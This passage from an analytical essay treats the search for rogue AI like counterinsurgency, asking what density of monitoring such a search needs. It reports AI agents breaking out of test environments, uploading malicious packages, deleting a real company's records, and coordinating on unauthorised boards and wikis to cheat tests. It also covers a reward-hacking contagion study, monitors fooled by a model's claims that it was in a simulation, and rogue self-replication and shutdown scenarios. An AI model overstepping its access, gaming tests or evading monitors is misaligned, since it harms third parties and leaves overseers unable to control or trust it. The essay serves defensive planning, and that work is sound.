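A search with a 50% chance of finding each copy will almost certainly reveal that rogue AI is present, but it has almost no chance of finding all ten copies. A government can win a counterinsurgency while a few insurgents remain at large, but one surviving copy of an AI might be able to replace all the others. If the copies communicate, the table understates the chance of finding them all, because one copy may lead investigators to the rest, as defectors did in Iraq.

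Average density is as misleading for computers as it is for countries. An average of 20 monitors per 1,000 servers could mean 22 per 1,000 for 900,000 servers in large data centres and 2 per 1,000 for 100,000 servers scattered elsewhere. Rogue AI that could choose where to run would choose the scattered servers, so the lowest density matters more than the average.

### How Anthropic found four break-ins

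In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched its records for cases of models attacking real systems. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes four incidents, all during tests of its Claude models' hacking ability. Each model was told to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

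Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

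Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI agents it relied on for this search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

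The first scan covered about 0.03% as many transcripts as the last one, yet it found three of the four incidents. The four incidents involved seven test runs. If each run left one transcript, a random sample of 141,000 would have had about a 0.2% chance of including any of them. This is the strongest argument for applying the idea of an area of operations to the search for rogue AI. But limiting the search to one area is also dangerous, because the fourth incident lay outside the area Anthropic had drawn, where extra reviewers would not have looked.

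Human labour limits this kind of search less than it limits patrols. About 380 people would need a full year to read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at five minutes each, and five minutes is very little for test runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours. AI can do most of this reading, but people may still have to deal with false alarms. A monitoring system that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000 would produce 481,000 false alarms in a search of this size.

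Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Each model worked alone and kept to its assigned task, so none was rogue AI in the sense of resisting being stopped. Even so, the January incident was not found until August, and an AI that tried to hide would presumably be harder to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, not covered by these findings, in which the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet.

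### What outsiders found on other websites

OpenAI's agents were more numerous, and they did coordinate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days in July. People had previously believed that only one or two were involved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged at least 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to get past a hacking test.

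Two databases of past wars commonly differ by a factor of two on how many insurgents there were. Here, the first belief about the number of attackers was wrong by a factor of at least 350, so a ratio of defenders to rogue agents would have been meaningless before the investigation. Three investigators for 1,200 agents is 2.5 per 1,000, about the density of ordinary policing in the United States. This does not mean that 2.5 per 1,000 is enough, because these investigators arrived after the attack and OpenAI could give them its records.

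In September 2026 Reuters reported that researchers searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity had found more than 15,000 edits by another group of agents on a German wiki for programmers. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, using the wiki to trade answers to a timed test. OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and that it had disclosed the relevant incidents.

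Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that volunteers soon found at least 12 more websites the agents had used. Between May and July, agents made almost 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher to help each other with tasks. They exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get data from a public FBI crime-statistics site.

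These agents had permission to use the web, and OpenAI probably ran them on servers it controlled. If every one of those servers had been monitored, coverage would have been complete by the server measure, but outsiders found their evidence on wikis and in a university's public log. A useful density figure would therefore have to cover the places where agents act as well as the machines they run on.

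None of these cases shows whether people could find an AI that had escaped its owner's control altogether. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classes breaking into systems and breaking out of test environments as things that have already happened, but full escape as still hypothetical. METR (2026) also searched its own tests, and said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

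### Copying instead of recruiting

*Rogue replication* usually means an AI copying itself, obtaining computing power and avoiding being shut down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once a population of such AIs is spread across systems with no common authority, nobody can enforce a shutdown everywhere. It places this problem at the edge of what organisations deploying agents can address through their own rules. In 2024 METR published a threat model of rogue replication by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, which Vermeer cites as one of the scenarios in which an AI uses the internet to copy itself around the world and coordinate its copies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that such an AI would have no single off switch, and that frontier agents have already attempted to copy themselves in controlled tests.

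An insurgency needs recruits, and a government can make recruiting harder by settling people's grievances. An AI that copies itself needs no recruits, so the political side of counterinsurgency has no obvious counterpart. Vermeer does think ways to deter, coerce or persuade rogue AI could be part of an overall strategy, but he leaves them out of his assessment.

The reason for permanent posts is also different. Villagers need lasting protection before they will inform on insurgents. Collecting a server's logs does not require that protection, but continuous monitoring still matters because an AI could move onto a machine after an inspection. A large foreign army may also drive people to join an insurgency, while extra monitoring has no similar effect on servers. Legitimacy still matters to the machines' owners, and companies and foreign governments may refuse to let investigators in, especially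 if the investigators want to read private data.

*How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) offers a comparison better suited to AI that copies itself. To eradicate a pest, people must remove it faster than it breeds and then find the last breeding individuals, but they don't need to win anyone's loyalty. The comparison fits poorly in another way, because a pest cannot read the plans of the people hunting it.

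Armies can also seal off an area to keep insurgents from leaving. Vermeer examined an internet shutdown as one way for the United States to contain a globally distributed rogue AI on short notice. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks the most manageable. It has 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. But stored copies of the addresses would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI might not need names. Physically cutting the network would be much harder because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through.

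Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to work reliably against an AI that had spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis was essential, and that governments should plan together before one occurred. He did not examine local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre. These are more like ordinary searches and depend on knowing where the AI is. His pessimism about global measures therefore does not tell us how well good local coverage could work.

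Investigators also have to establish that they are dealing with rogue AI. In one scenario from RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players acting as senior American security officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack. RAND reports that they learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. An attack by a foreign government would call for a very different response.

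### Whether the defending AI is reliable

The Afghan government's 300,000 soldiers and police were of little use when many would not fight. A force of AI monitors could also be much weaker than it looks if the monitors failed to do their job.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence that one AI agent's misconduct can influence others. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault.

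When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier code in a shared record, which labelled it accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if not. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of that gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too. But in a controlled comparison using the main model, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

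Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code. Vaid instructed one agent in each network to always cheat and 64 to always submit honest code. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. The 64 honest agents amounted to 250 per 1,000, but their number mattered less than what they did. Cheating rose to 30% within a few rounds when they stayed silent, but was only 12% when they posted warnings that the test was faulty.

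Cheating spread even when it was caught. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that such rankings may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model.

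Cheating on a task falls far short of changing sides. The agents used a method their operator had forbidden, but they were still trying to complete the operator's task. They did not adopt an opponent's goal, hide rogue AI or resist being shut down. The cheating also did not always persist. Within the same conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

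The study does give a reason to expect monitors' failures to be linked. Suppose ten monitors check the same rogue agent, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten may miss it in one case out of ten, as often as a single monitor would.

An honest monitor can also be wrong. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents in its assessment, its new live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. However, a set of monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they believed the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which describes agents that reconstruct AI security incidents, warns that these agents can fail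 in the same ways as the agents they test. It has a person handle three kinds of cases that the agents cannot resolve.

### What would have to be measured

Before setting a density figure, planners would need to know how much computing power could run a dangerous model, where it is, and how much of it someone monitors. They would also need to know how often a search finds an AI that is there. Companies could test this by placing harmless test agents in their systems and counting how many the monitors find. The test agents would have to try to hide, because the models in Anthropic's four incidents did not, so those incidents show only how well a search finds models that aren't hiding.

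Investigators can also compare two independent searches to estimate how many agents both missed. Suppose the first search finds 60 agents and the second finds 50, including 30 that the first also found. The second search has then found half of the first search's 60. If it works equally well on the rest, its 50 finds are half of all the agents, so there are about 100 in total. The two searches found 80 different agents, so they missed about 20. If both searches tend to miss the same agents, the real number is higher. Applied to Anthropic's first and last scans, this calculation suggests that Anthropic missed no incidents, but this is weak evidence because both scans relied on AI and the last followed up on the first.

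Planners would also have to compare how fast a rogue AI copies itself with how long it takes to detect a copy, get permission to enter the machine, and remove the copy. They would need to know the rate of false alarms, the hours people spend on each, and how often different monitors miss the same agent.

All of this would describe the effort, but not how much of it is enough. The density studies by IDA and Friedman compared dozens of wars that governments had won and lost, and neither found a threshold at 20 per 1,000. There are no completed campaigns against escaped AI to compare. Researchers could run repeated exercises with hidden test agents, vary the coverage, and record how often the searchers found every copy, but the results would apply only to AI that hides about as well as the test agents.
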